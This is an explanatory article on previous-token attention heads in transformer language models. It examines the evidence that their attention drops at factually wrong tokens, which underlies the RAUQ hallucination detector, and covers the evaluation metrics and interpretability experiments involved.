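# Previous-token attention heads and factual errors in language model output

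## Attention, generation and factual error: the terms needed

A transformer language model is a program that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Units in the model called attention heads determine how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one. Some of them, called previous-token heads, draw mainly on the immediately preceding token in almost any text. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* that in certain heads, attention to the preceding token falls when the model writes something false. They used this observation to build an error detector called RAUQ. A first version of the paper circulated in 2025.

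In their opening example, they asked Llama-3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, what King Henry is holding in the portrait of Henry VIII. The right answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model wrote "falcon". At that token, one head's attention to the previous token dropped sharply, after staying fairly high elsewhere in the answer. Whether such a drop regularly accompanies errors, whether a detector can use it, and whether it explains why the model went wrong are separate questions, and a yes to one doesn't settle the others. The drop could be regular but too small to catch errors with, or it could catch errors well and still be a by-product of whatever caused them.

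Detectors that use attention weights are of practical interest largely because they are fast. Many existing detectors make the model answer the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. On Llama-3.1 8B, Vazhentsev and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds for an ordinary answer and between 6 and 11 seconds for five detectors of this type. The model already computes attention weights as it writes an answer, so a detector can read them in a single pass and add less than 1% to the running time. Customers can't use this method when a company returns only text, because they have no access to the attention weights.

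### How an attention head works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, followed by a small network that processes every position separately, so information moves between positions only through the heads. The 2017 model had six layers in each of its two halves, with eight heads per layer. The head in the falcon example is the 25th in the 29th layer of its model.

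A head uses three learned matrices to turn the vector at each position into three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To find out how much position i should draw on position j, it multiplies the query at i with the key at j (a dot product) and divides by the square root of d, the length of those vectors. This gives a score:

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

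a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 1)) + exp(s(i, 2)) + … + exp(s(i, i))]

The sum in the denominator stops at i because a text-generating model masks out later positions, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The head's output at position i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A large weight on a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing to this sum, so weight alone does not measure influence.

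The weights at a position add up to 1 because the denominator is the sum of the numerators. In the four-token text "Henry holds a falcon", the last token's weight on the preceding token, "a", is a(4, 3). The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Scores at "falcon" | Weight on "Henry" | on "holds" | on "a" | on "falcon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 3, 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 4, 0, 3, 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
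| 1, 0, 0.8, 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Each line sums to 1, so the half that "a" loses between the first line and either of the others must go to other tokens. In the second line, the score for "a" is unchanged, but its weight falls because the score for "Henry" has risen. In the third, the score for "a" has dropped, and the other three tokens all gain weight. The 0.26 alone is not enough to tell which of these happened. This matters in real models, where an attention sink (a token, often the first in the sequence, that receives much attention while carrying little meaning) can take a large share of a head's weight.

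### Generating text one token at a time

To write an answer, the model processes the prompt and whatever it has written so far. One more learned transformation and a softmax then convert the last layer's vector at the newest position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token. Vazhentsev and colleagues use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. The program appends that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer ends or reaches a length limit.

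The attention weights at a wrong token are computed only after that token has been chosen. When the model outputs the probabilities from which "falcon" is chosen, the last position in the text is still the word before it. "Falcon" gets a query and its own row of attention weights only on the next pass, after the program has fed it back in.

Feeding tokens back also carries errors forward, because every later prediction depends on the wrong token as much as on the right ones. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* that a false claim early in an answer can lead to more false claims. A model can give high probability to a continuation that follows naturally from its own mistake.

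### What counts as a factual error

The smallest unit that can be wrong is the token. The answer about the portrait becomes false at the token "falcon". A name may span several tokens, however, and someone then has to decide which of them to count as the error. The next larger unit is the claim, a single statement that a reader could check. A long sentence may contain several claims.

Judging a whole answer requires a rule for combining the judgements of its parts, and these rules differ a good deal. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, use both a strict rule and a lenient one. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, they count an answer as an error if it contains any unsupported stretch of text. On LongWiki, which consists of long encyclopaedic answers, they combine the share of claims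 that Wikipedia supports with the number of supported claims, measured against a quota of 32, and count an answer as an error if the result falls below 0.5. A single false sentence may therefore hardly affect the verdict on a LongWiki answer.

Errors also differ in what they conflict with. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates factuality, meaning correctness about the world, from hallucination, which it defines by the material the model had access to. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the supplied text or adds something the text does not support. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, as when a model describes the collections of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. A false answer is therefore not always a hallucination. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, which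 has been false since Paris 2024 but agrees with its training data, so *HalluLens* does not class it as a hallucination. A correct answer can also conflict with the supplied text. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly answers that Google was founded in 1998 when the document it was given says 2001.

In everyday usage, "hallucination" refers more loosely to any fluent output that is false or unsupported by the input. The distinction still matters for an attention-based detector, because output that contradicts a document in the prompt may not produce the same attention patterns as output that recalls a portrait incorrectly.

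Being wrong is also different from being uncertain. Uncertainty in language generation has no generally accepted formal definition, but it roughly means that the model spreads probability over several continuations instead of concentrating it on one. Vashurin and colleagues note that a model may split probability between two wordings of the same correct answer, and this kind of uncertainty has no bearing on truth. A model that has learned a popular misconception can also repeat it with full confidence. Vazhentsev and colleagues examined the false answers to which their own detector gave low uncertainty and found that most were common misbeliefs.

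How well uncertainty tracks error therefore has to be measured case by case. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty scores on four datasets and found that their association with hallucination varied widely and was often weak. The three models tested, two versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral 7B, are small and old, so the exact figures may not hold for larger or newer models. Uncertainty and error are still distinct concepts, whichever model is used.

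### Scoring uncertainty, answers and detectors

Testing a detector requires two scores for every answer. The detector computes an uncertainty score without using the correct answer, and a quality score comes from comparing the answer with a reference or a source.

One of the simplest uncertainty scores is the perplexity score, the mean negative log probability of the generated tokens. For an answer of N tokens with probabilities p(1) to p(N) it is

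−[log p(1) + log p(2) + … + log p(N)] / N

Perplexity in the strict sense is the exponential of this number, which ranks answers in the same order. Four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a score of 0.11. If one of the four has a probability of 0.1 instead, the score rises to 0.65. If that doubtful token appears in a forty-token answer whose other tokens all have a probability of 0.9, the score is only 0.16. Taking the mean keeps long answers from looking uncertain merely because they are long, but it also dilutes the effect of a single doubtful token.

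Much of this research measures output quality with AlignScore, a trained model that scores from 0 to 1 how well one text supports another. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes the procedure. The program splits the supporting text into chunks of about 350 tokens and the text under test into sentences. It then compares every sentence with every chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages those scores. In question answering, Vashurin and colleagues treat the model's answer as the supporting text and the reference answer as the text under test, so that a correct answer with an added explanation still scores well. A false addition may therefore lower the score only slightly. For summaries, Vazhentsev and colleagues compare the summary with the source document, so the score measures faithfulness to that document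 rather than agreement with a reference answer.

AlignScore also makes mistakes on the kind of detail that factual errors often involve. Wang and colleagues changed "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" in a correct sentence about Napoleon's wife, and AlignScore still gave it 0.97. Removing the comma from "2,000 ft" in a correct sentence about the Blue Ridge Mountains lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.02. These experiments will therefore count some right answers as wrong and some wrong answers as right.

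There are two common ways to grade the detector using these two numbers. One is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC requires each answer to be labelled right or wrong, so when quality is a continuous number, the researcher has to choose a threshold. Vazhentsev and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 for question answering and summaries. Vashurin and colleagues object that such thresholds have been quite arbitrary, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

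The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, avoids the threshold. It measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers rises as one discards the most uncertain ones, relative to what an ideal ordering would achieve:

PRR = (area for the detector − area for random order) / (area for ideal order − area for random order)

Each area is measured under a curve that plots average answer quality against the share of answers rejected. Suppose a model gives six answers and a detector ranks them from most to least uncertain. In that order, the answers are wrong, right, wrong, right, right and right. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and up to half of the answers can be rejected.

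| Answers rejected | Mean quality, detector's order | Ideal order | Random order (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Summing the gains over random order at the three rejection steps approximates the areas. The sums are 0.55 for the detector and 0.80 for the ideal order, and their ratio, the PRR, is about 0.69. The AUROC of the same ranking is 0.88, because the wrong answer ranks as more uncertain in seven of the eight possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer. Neither number is the percentage of errors caught, and a PRR of 0.4 is better than an AUROC of 0.4, which is below chance.

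PRR also depends on the range of rejection rates used to calculate it. Vazhentsev and colleagues stop at 50%, reasoning that nobody would want to discard more than half of a model's answers. *ReDAct* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should defer to a larger model, uses the same limit because heavy rejection can artificially inflate quality. Agnimo and colleagues use the full range from 0 to 100%, so their PRR values should not be compared directly with those for RAUQ.

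Vashurin and colleagues grouped the answers of two models by length. The perplexity score had a PRR of 0.71 on answers of one or two characters and 0.26 on answers of more than 210 characters. Dilution by averaging is one plausible reason for the drop, but the short answers in their benchmark come largely from multiple-choice questions and the long ones from other tasks, so the type of task may also contribute.

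## Previous-token heads: how they are found and what they do

Heads that attend mainly to the preceding token turn up in many transformer language models, and finding them in a given model takes little more than an average. One runs the model on a text, records every head's attention weights and works out how much weight goes, on average, from a token to the one before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call this average the previous-token score. For a text of n tokens it is

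[a(2, 1) + a(3, 2) + … + a(n, n−1)] / (n − 1)

They used texts of the kind the model trains on and took the mean over ten of them.

A head's attention weights for one text form a square table called the attention matrix. Each row corresponds to a token that attends, and each column to a token that receives attention. A token's weight on itself lies on the diagonal, and its weight on the preceding token lies one place to the left. The matrix below gives all the weights for the invented example "Henry holds a falcon".

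| Attending token | Weight on "Henry" | on "holds" | on "a" | on "falcon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Henry" | 1.00 | | | |
| "holds" | 0.80 | 0.20 | | |
| "a" | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 | |
| "falcon" | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The three previous-token weights are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.76, so the score is 2.31 / 3 = 0.77. A head that spread its attention evenly would have weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 in those places and a score of 0.36, which is fairly high only because the text is so short. Over 100 tokens, an even spread gives a score of 0.04.

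In a long text, a change at a single token also barely affects the average. If the weight at one token in a hundred falls from 0.76 to 0.26, the score falls by only 0.005. A head can therefore have a high score and still attend elsewhere at particular tokens. The drop that Vazhentsev and colleagues report is local in this way.

### A matter of degree

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads. In 69 of them, the preceding token gets more weight on average than the token at any other fixed distance. By that loose criterion, nearly half the heads are previous-token heads, but they vary widely in strength. Head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11, both counted from zero) gives the preceding token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined, a weight of 0.99. Head 3.3 gives it about twice as much, a weight of two thirds.

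Researchers have to choose a cut-off on such a scale. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) measures selectivity, which is the weight on the preceding token divided by the weight each token would get if the head spread its attention evenly. Xu classes a head as a previous-token head if its selectivity is at least 30 and no other type fits it better, but includes it in the group of heads for an experiment only if its selectivity is at least 100. The number of heads in three models with about a billion active parameters depends on the threshold as follows:

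| Model | All heads | Selectivity of at least 50 | At least 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 13 | 8 |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 11 | 9 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 12 | 8 |

A head can pass the threshold of a hundred times the even share while most of its attention goes to tokens other than the preceding one. Xu's test sequences have 256 tokens, so a selectivity of 100 under the published formula means a weight of about 0.39 on the preceding token. The true weight may be lower. The formula cannot give more than 255 on such sequences, but Xu reports a selectivity of about 98 million for one head in Pythia 1B. Presumably the calculation divided by the weight that the head actually gave to the other tokens, as Xu does elsewhere for a smaller model. In that case, a selectivity of 100 corresponds to a weight of only 0.28.

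Studies also differ in which token positions they measure. Olsson and colleagues average over all positions in natural text, whereas Xu uses the attention weights at only the last token of an artificial sequence. When Xu repeated the classification at five positions in a model of 124 million parameters, seven of nine previous-token heads kept their label. Other researchers identify the head by looking at a plot. RAUQ selects the highest-scoring head in each layer instead of using a threshold, so it always selects one, even if the score is low.

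### How a head locates the preceding token

A head can regularly give the preceding token the highest score only if its queries and keys contain information about position. GPT-2 small has 1,024 learned position vectors, one for each place in the text, and adds the corresponding one to each token's vector before the first layer. A head could in principle learn to match each position vector with the one before it.

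GPT-2 small does not seem to work this way. Averaging the position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring tokens share the same vector, hardly changes the model's output, and its main previous-token heads still attend to the preceding token. The heads must get precise information about token order from somewhere else.

The position information likely comes from the mask that stops tokens from attending to later ones. Some heads in the first layers spread their attention roughly evenly over all earlier tokens. Since the second token has one predecessor and the fiftieth has forty-nine, what these heads add to each vector changes steadily along the text. Heads such as 2.2 and 3.3 then use this gradient to give higher scores to tokens further along in the text, while giving a low score to any token that matches the current one. Because the mask excludes later tokens and the penalty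 excludes the current one, the preceding token gets the highest score.

In an invented example, suppose the scores at the fifth token rise by one per position, from 1 to 5, and the penalty then lowers the last score to 1. The softmax turns the resulting scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1 into weights of 0.03, 0.08, 0.23, 0.62 and 0.03. The preceding token gets the most weight, but a good deal goes to its neighbours, much as in head 3.3.

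Head 4.11 is more precise because it uses the output of these earlier heads. Its raw scores peak sharply at the preceding token, without needing a penalty on the current one. Blurring the positional information just before layer 2 badly disrupts head 2.2, but blurring it just before layer 4 has little effect on head 4.11. However, the pattern of head 4.11 also breaks down when every fifth token is prevented from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3. This account is based on close inspection of a few heads in one small model, and other models may locate the preceding token differently.

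Many newer models, including the Llama and Pythia families, have no position vectors of this kind. They use rotary position encodings, which act on the queries and keys inside each head. A head treats two numbers of a query or key as an arrow in a plane and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. With an angle of θ per position, the query at i turns by iθ and the key at j by jθ. The dot product of the two arrows is then

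L · cos(α + (i − j)θ)

where L is the product of their lengths and α is the angle between them before turning. The positions enter only through the distance i − j, so the same rule works anywhere in the text. If the head's learned matrices produce an α equal to −θ, the expression becomes L · cos((i − j − 1)θ), which is largest when j is i − 1.

If θ is 1 radian, the cosine is 0.54 for the current token, 1 for the preceding one, 0.54 for the token two back and −0.42 for the token three back. If L is 10 after the usual scaling, the softmax over these four tokens gives the preceding token a weight of 0.98. For the token seven back, the arrow has turned almost full circle and the cosine is 0.96, so one pair of numbers is not enough in a longer text. Real heads have many pairs that turn at different speeds. A second pair with the same preference and a θ of 0.3 has a cosine of −0.23 at seven tokens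 back, which brings that token's total score well below the preceding token's.

With rotary encodings, a head can therefore find the preceding token without help from earlier layers. Consistent with this, Xu found some strong previous-token heads in the first layer of OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which both use rotary encodings. The strongest heads are deeper, in layer 11 of OLMo 1B and layer 8 of OLMoE, so the first layer is a possible place for such heads but not the usual one.

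### How far the token itself matters

With either method, a head's attention can still depend on content, because the head computes its queries and keys from vectors that also carry the token's identity and, after the first layer, information about the surrounding text. In the rotary formula, both L and α can change from token to token. A head attends by position alone only to the extent that its matrices filter out all other information.

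A simple case of interference occurs in GPT-2 small, where the penalty that keeps heads like 2.2 from attending to the current token also applies to any token that looks the same. When a word occurs twice in a row, the penalty also reduces attention to the preceding token, and the head attends to the wrong tokens. Even head 4.11 is less reliable at these repeats.

The Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* lists further exceptions in a model with two layers and eight heads per layer. The model's previous-token head, 0.0, attends almost entirely to the preceding token in most places. At "to" and at full stops, it often attends to the current token instead, and at "Barcelona" in one sentence it gives substantial weight to the beginning-of-text marker. In "I've", it attends from "ve" to "I", skipping the two tokens that make up the apostrophe. When the preceding token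 is "a" or "an", the head tends to attend to the token before that.

These exceptions occur in ordinary web text and follow from punctuation and grammar. A noun after "a" can have a low previous-token weight in this head even if the sentence is true. Factual errors often involve names and numbers, which also follow particular kinds of words more often than others. Anyone who compares the weights at wrong tokens with the average elsewhere in an answer therefore has to rule out that a difference arises because the two groups contain different kinds of tokens.

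Changes in the wider context can have less effect on previous-token heads. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a group of heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". They added sentences that mention Mary again and measured each head's attention to the token it normally attends to. With the rest of the model held at its average activity, this attention weight changed by no more than about 0.05 for most heads, including the previous-token heads. These results are averages over many prompts with the same structure, so larger changes at individual tokens could cancel out.

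### What the head copies

The model adds a head's output at a position to the vector already there, so the vector accumulates information from different heads. A previous-token head adds a transformed version of the preceding token's vector. The vector at that position then encodes the current token and, in a separate set of directions, the token before it. The head copies information about the preceding token for later layers to use, which need not make the model any more likely to output that token again.

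The best-understood use of this record is the induction circuit, a pair of heads that continues a sequence the model has already seen, so that after A B … A it predicts B. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the text "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". GPT-2 splits "Nathan" into "N" (A) and "athan" (B), so the circuit predicts "athan" after the second "N".

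1. At "athan", the previous-token head attends to "N" and adds to the vector a record that the preceding token is "N".
2. At the second "N", an induction head in a later layer forms a query that represents "N".
3. The same head's key at "athan" represents the record "preceded by N". Query and key match, so the score is high and "athan" receives much of the attention.
4. The value vector at "athan" represents the token itself, and the head's output raises the probability that "athan" comes next.

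The circuit works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occur together in the training data. Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads with a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times, because only the repetition makes the sequence predictable.

A single layer cannot do this in an ordinary transformer. The score between two positions depends only on the vectors at those two positions, and before any head has run, the vector at "athan" holds no trace of the "N" in front of it. Olsson and colleagues confirmed the point by changing the architecture. They mixed each key with the key of the preceding token, in a proportion that the model could learn:

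new k(j) = w · k(j) + (1 − w) · k(j−1)

Mixing each token's key with the preceding token's key provides the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to carry. One-layer models normally do not show the sudden improvement in using earlier context that occurs when induction heads form. With mixed keys, a one-layer model showed this improvement, and a two-layer model showed it earlier in training than usual. The one-layer model therefore needed the identity of the preceding token to improve, but that information did not have to come from an attention head.

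Some circuits use the same record for other purposes. Nainani and colleagues describe how this works in the sentence about John and Mary. Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "and". At the second "John", induction heads attend to that "and", which signals that John has already appeared. Other heads use this signal to reduce attention to "John", and the model ends the sentence with "Mary".

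Induction does not always require a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of a second method, in which an early head attends to previous copies of the current token and copies their position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one. When a model has two ways to do the same thing, damaging one may not affect its output.

### Replacing and removing the heads

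An attention pattern alone does not prove that a head's output matters. To test whether it does, researchers can change what the head attends to and leave the rest of the model as it is. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports such an experiment in a comment printed with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His team trained transformers with two attention layers and without the small networks that normally follow each one. They usually found one previous-token head in the first layer and one induction head in the second.

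Loss is the mean negative log probability that the model gives to the actual next token of a text. Switching the previous-token head off raised the loss. Replacing its attention with an exact pattern, in which every token attends only to its predecessor, eliminated 99% of that increase. A similarly simple pattern for the induction head eliminated only about 65% of the corresponding increase, so the previous-token head was much easier to describe.

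So the head's departures from exact previous-token attention contributed almost nothing to prediction on average. But factual errors are possible at only a small share of the tokens in any text, and the remaining 1% could be concentrated in those tokens. The comment is also brief and does not break the result down by model or token type.

One can also redirect a previous-token head to the wrong token. GPT-2 small can repeat a phrase from earlier in its prompt, and in one such prompt it gives "turtle" a 99% probability after "ninja". If one alters the attention of head 4.11 so that "pirate" carries a false record of being preceded by "ninja", and doubles the head's output, the probability of "pirate" rises to 65% and that of "turtle" falls to 26%. The model uses the false record, as expected from the account of the induction circuit. Without the doubling, the prediction barely changes, probably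 because weaker previous-token heads still supply the correct record.

The two-head circuit is only part of what induction heads do. The Alignment Forum post tested it by giving the induction heads their normal input along the paths the circuit needs and input from an unrelated text along all others. When the keys depended only on the preceding token as read by head 0.0, and the queries and values stayed intact, the model kept 79% of the induction heads' normal benefit. When the queries and values were also restricted to the paths in the two-head circuit, it kept 35%. These figures are lower than Scherlis's 99% because he idealised one head's attention and left every other head's contribution in place, whereas the post also removed those other contributions.

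Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran a similar test on what appears to be the same model and found that the minimal circuit explains a share of 28.2%. They scored the absolute change in loss at every token, so better predictions in one place could not offset worse predictions in another. The share rose to 73.5% when they allowed for heads that attend to the current token, for matches over the last three tokens instead of one, and for an induction head that also repeats earlier words without any match. In the post, a refined account reached 86%, and adding a crude rule for the exceptions after "a" and around quotation marks, full stops and "to" brought it to 89%. The exceptions therefore have a small but measurable effect on the model's predictions.

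Experiments on larger models mostly involve removing heads. Xu zeroed the output of the previous-token heads with a selectivity of at least 100. Xu tested the model on 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each containing a random pair A B once and ending with A. The model scores a point if it gives B the highest probability. As a control, Xu removed randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removing previous-token heads | After removing random heads |
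|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The baselines are very low. Pythia 1B's 4.05% is 81 correct answers out of 2,000, and OLMo's 1.00% is 20. Guessing among the 9,900 tokens from which Xu drew the pairs would yield about 0.01%, so the models do have some of the ability. A fall from 81 to zero is unlikely to be chance. But these models rarely show the ability on this test, so the drop to zero is much less dramatic than a drop from 80% would be.

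The control is weaker than it looks because its three figures are identical to those Xu gives for a separate experiment on three or four induction heads per model, so they may come from removing fewer heads, in different layers, than the previous-token experiment did. The effect of removing random heads also varies widely in Pythia 1B. When Xu repeated a control for a larger set of induction heads with eight more random choices, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%, compared with 36.05% for the original choice. None of these reached zero, which supports the view that the previous-token heads matter, but a single control value of 4.40% is little evidence of what a typical random removal does. In OLMoE, removing the random heads alone eliminated 3.5 of the model's 4.8 percentage points.

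Removing one head at a time can fail to show the effect. In the 124-million-parameter model, whose baseline accuracy was 16.1%, Xu found that removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, while removing a single induction head lowered it by five to ten points. Other previous-token heads may have compensated for the removed one, especially since the model's strongest previous-token head was not among the three.

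Removing a head while freezing every other head's attention pattern can make a previous-token head look unimportant when it is not. A previous-token head helps induction mainly by changing where a later head attends, and freezing the patterns preserves this contribution even after the head is removed. Olsson and colleagues removed single heads more than 50,000 times, and their main comparison uses results with the patterns frozen.

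These experiments are good evidence that previous-token heads carry local information forward and that later heads use it to copy. The evidence is strongest for two-layer models. None of the researchers set out to measure factual error, and their tests could not have revealed it, because random token sequences are neither true nor false, and loss on web text measures how well a model predicts the text, whether or not the text is accurate.

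Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a newspaper article that mentions "the Newport Folk Festival and the Newport Jazz Festival". At the second "Newport", their model leans towards "Folk" because that word followed the first one. When they disabled part of the induction mechanism, the model did better on "Jazz". The wrong prediction came from a copying circuit that was working as it should, so a model can make errors without any failure in its previous-token heads. Testing whether these heads' attention still tends to drop at wrong tokens requires answers marked as right or wrong.

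## The reported drop in attention on wrong tokens

As evidence for the drop, Vazhentsev and colleagues plot the attention weights of individual answers that contain an error, which can indicate whether the weight falls at the wrong token itself. They also compare average weights between groups of right and wrong answers. This comparison can indicate whether the weight is lower over a wrong answer as a whole, which can happen without any fall at the wrong token.

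### Plots of individual answers

The question about the portrait of Henry VIII comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Vazhentsev and colleagues plot the attention weight from each answer token to the token before it, for every head in layer 29 of Llama-3.1 8B. In most heads this weight is low throughout the answer, but in head 25 it falls at "falcon". The plot shows weights as colours, so readers can easily see the contrast but can't measure it exactly.

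An appendix adds ten plots of the same kind, two of them for Gemma-2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. The authors name the wrong word or phrase in seven of the ten. The table lists these seven and "falcon".

| Question or text to summarise | Model and layer | Wrong output | Reference or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| What King Henry is holding in the portrait | Llama-3.1 8B, 29 | "falcon" | Gloves and a dagger |
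| Where fortune cookies originated | Llama-3.1 8B, 30 | "Japan" | San Francisco, California, or an unknown place |
| Which UFO many scientists have shown to be extraterrestrial | Llama-3.1 8B, 30 | "Roswell UFO" | There is no such UFO |
| Who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" | Gemma-2 9B, 25 | "Mozart" | No recorded composer, or a French folk song |
| Where one can see real ghosts | Gemma-2 9B, 25 | "to a cemetery" | Nowhere |
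| News report on a benefit fraud trial | Llama-3.1 8B, 30 | "10" (months) | No length of sentence given |
| News report on the sale of a 1916 Irish proclamation | Llama-3.1 8B, 30 | "50,000" (euros) | No price given |
| News report on a boy hit by a car in London | Llama-3.1 8B, 30 | "15" (years old) | No age given for the boy |

These errors differ in kind. "Mozart" is a plain false attribution. The questions about UFOs and ghosts presuppose something false, so the model has already gone wrong when it starts to name a UFO or a place, whichever name it gives. The reference for fortune cookies allows that their origin is unknown, which makes "Japan" unsupported rather than clearly false. The numbers in the summaries are also unsupported. The report on the fraud trial quotes the sheriff as saying only a custodial sentence was possible, but gives no length, so ten months could be correct. If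 the drop occurs in all eight cases, it accompanies both false statements about the world and additions to a supplied text.

The remaining three plots cover translations from French and use layer 29 of Llama-3.1 8B. The model translated the headline "Des inédits déjà en écoute" literally, while the reference has "Previously Unpublished Tracks Released". It also translated literally a sentence about "le cousinage américain", which the reference renders as familiarity with America. In a sentence about a wanderer who liked to stay at home, it gave a key word the wrong meaning. Vazhentsev and colleagues do not name a wrong token in any of the three. A literal translation can miss the sense of a phrase even when each word is translated defensibly, so there may be no individual wrong token. These plots therefore add little support for the claim that attention drops exactly at the error.

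Even the eight clearer plots do not show how often the drop occurs. Suppose a head's weight varied from token to token for reasons unrelated to truth. In an answer with ten such weights, the lowest would be at the wrong token one time in ten, so 300 wrong answers would contain about 30 such cases. Fewer would look as sharp as "falcon", but a few would be enough for a paper's figures. If the authors had fixed the head in advance and drawn eight wrong answers at random, eight hits would be strong evidence, since chance would produce them once in a hundred million attempts. However, they present the plots as examples, and they do not report the share of wrong tokens at which the weight falls or the share of correct tokens at which it falls just as far.

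The plots also come from different layers. All nine plots for Llama-3.1 8B, which show the drop most clearly, come from layers 29 and 30, but RAUQ uses only layers 10 to 22 of that model.

### Averages over right and wrong answers

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers that Llama-3.1 8B gave on TruthfulQA, using AlignScore to score them. They first took the ten highest-scoring answers as correct and the ten lowest-scoring as incorrect. For each head in layers 22 and 29, they computed the previous-token score, which is the mean attention weight on the preceding token, over the answer only. Some heads had consistently higher scores in the correct answers than in the incorrect ones.

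Twenty answers make up about 2% of the dataset, and they come from its two extremes. Comparing extremes makes a relationship easier to see but exaggerates how well the weight would separate ordinary answers. Testing many heads can also produce false positives. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer, so two layers allow 64 comparisons, and about three would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

A further comparison uses only the head with the highest mean previous-token attention. This choice doesn't depend on which answers are correct, so it can't favour heads that happen to separate correct from incorrect answers. The selected head's weights were still clearly lower in incorrect answers (AlignScore below 0.1) than in correct ones (above 0.9). The paper also plots average answer quality against this head's mean weight and describes the correlation as notable. That plot includes answers of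 middling quality, but averaging the quality scores hides much of the variation between individual answers.

When Vazhentsev and colleagues averaged over all heads in the layer instead, the difference disappeared. They conclude that only a small subset of heads carries the signal. Dilution alone could nearly erase the difference. If one head's weight falls by 0.10 and the other 31 don't change, the layer mean falls by only 0.003. The difference would also disappear if some heads gave the preceding token more weight in wrong answers and others gave it less. The result therefore justifies examining heads separately, but it doesn't show what the other heads do.

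The step from a lower average to a fall at the wrong token is harder to justify. Suppose a head gives the preceding token a weight of 0.7 at words such as "is" and "of" and 0.4 at names, numbers and other content words, whether or not they are true. Two answers with nine weights each could then have these means:

| Answer | Weights of 0.7 | Weights of 0.4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 3 | 0.60 |
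| Wrong | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |

The wrong answer has a lower mean attention weight, even though no error caused any of its weights to fall. The same gap could arise if every token in the wrong answer had a slightly lower weight, perhaps because the model was uncertain from the start.

A real drop in attention at one token barely changes the average over a long answer, so a clear difference between group averages is more likely to reflect single wrong tokens if the answers are short.

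The two groups also consist of answers to different questions, so they may differ in length, subject and wording, any of which could affect the mean weight. Sampling several answers to the same question and comparing the right ones with the wrong ones would remove the differences in subject and much of the difference in wording.

### How far back the difference extends

Vazhentsev and colleagues repeated the comparison for tokens further back. For each k from 1 to 6, they took the mean of a(i, i−k), the weight on the token k places before the current one, and subtracted the mean for incorrect answers from the mean for correct ones. The difference was substantial at k = 1 and k = 2, though much larger at k = 1, and close to zero from k = 3 on. They therefore based their detector on the immediately preceding token alone.

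A previous-token head gives distant tokens little weight, so a small difference there doesn't necessarily mean that attention to them is uninformative. If the weight on the fifth token back is 0.02 in correct answers, it can't be more than 0.02 lower in incorrect ones. Dividing each difference by the usual weight at that distance would show whether attention to distant tokens changes proportionally.

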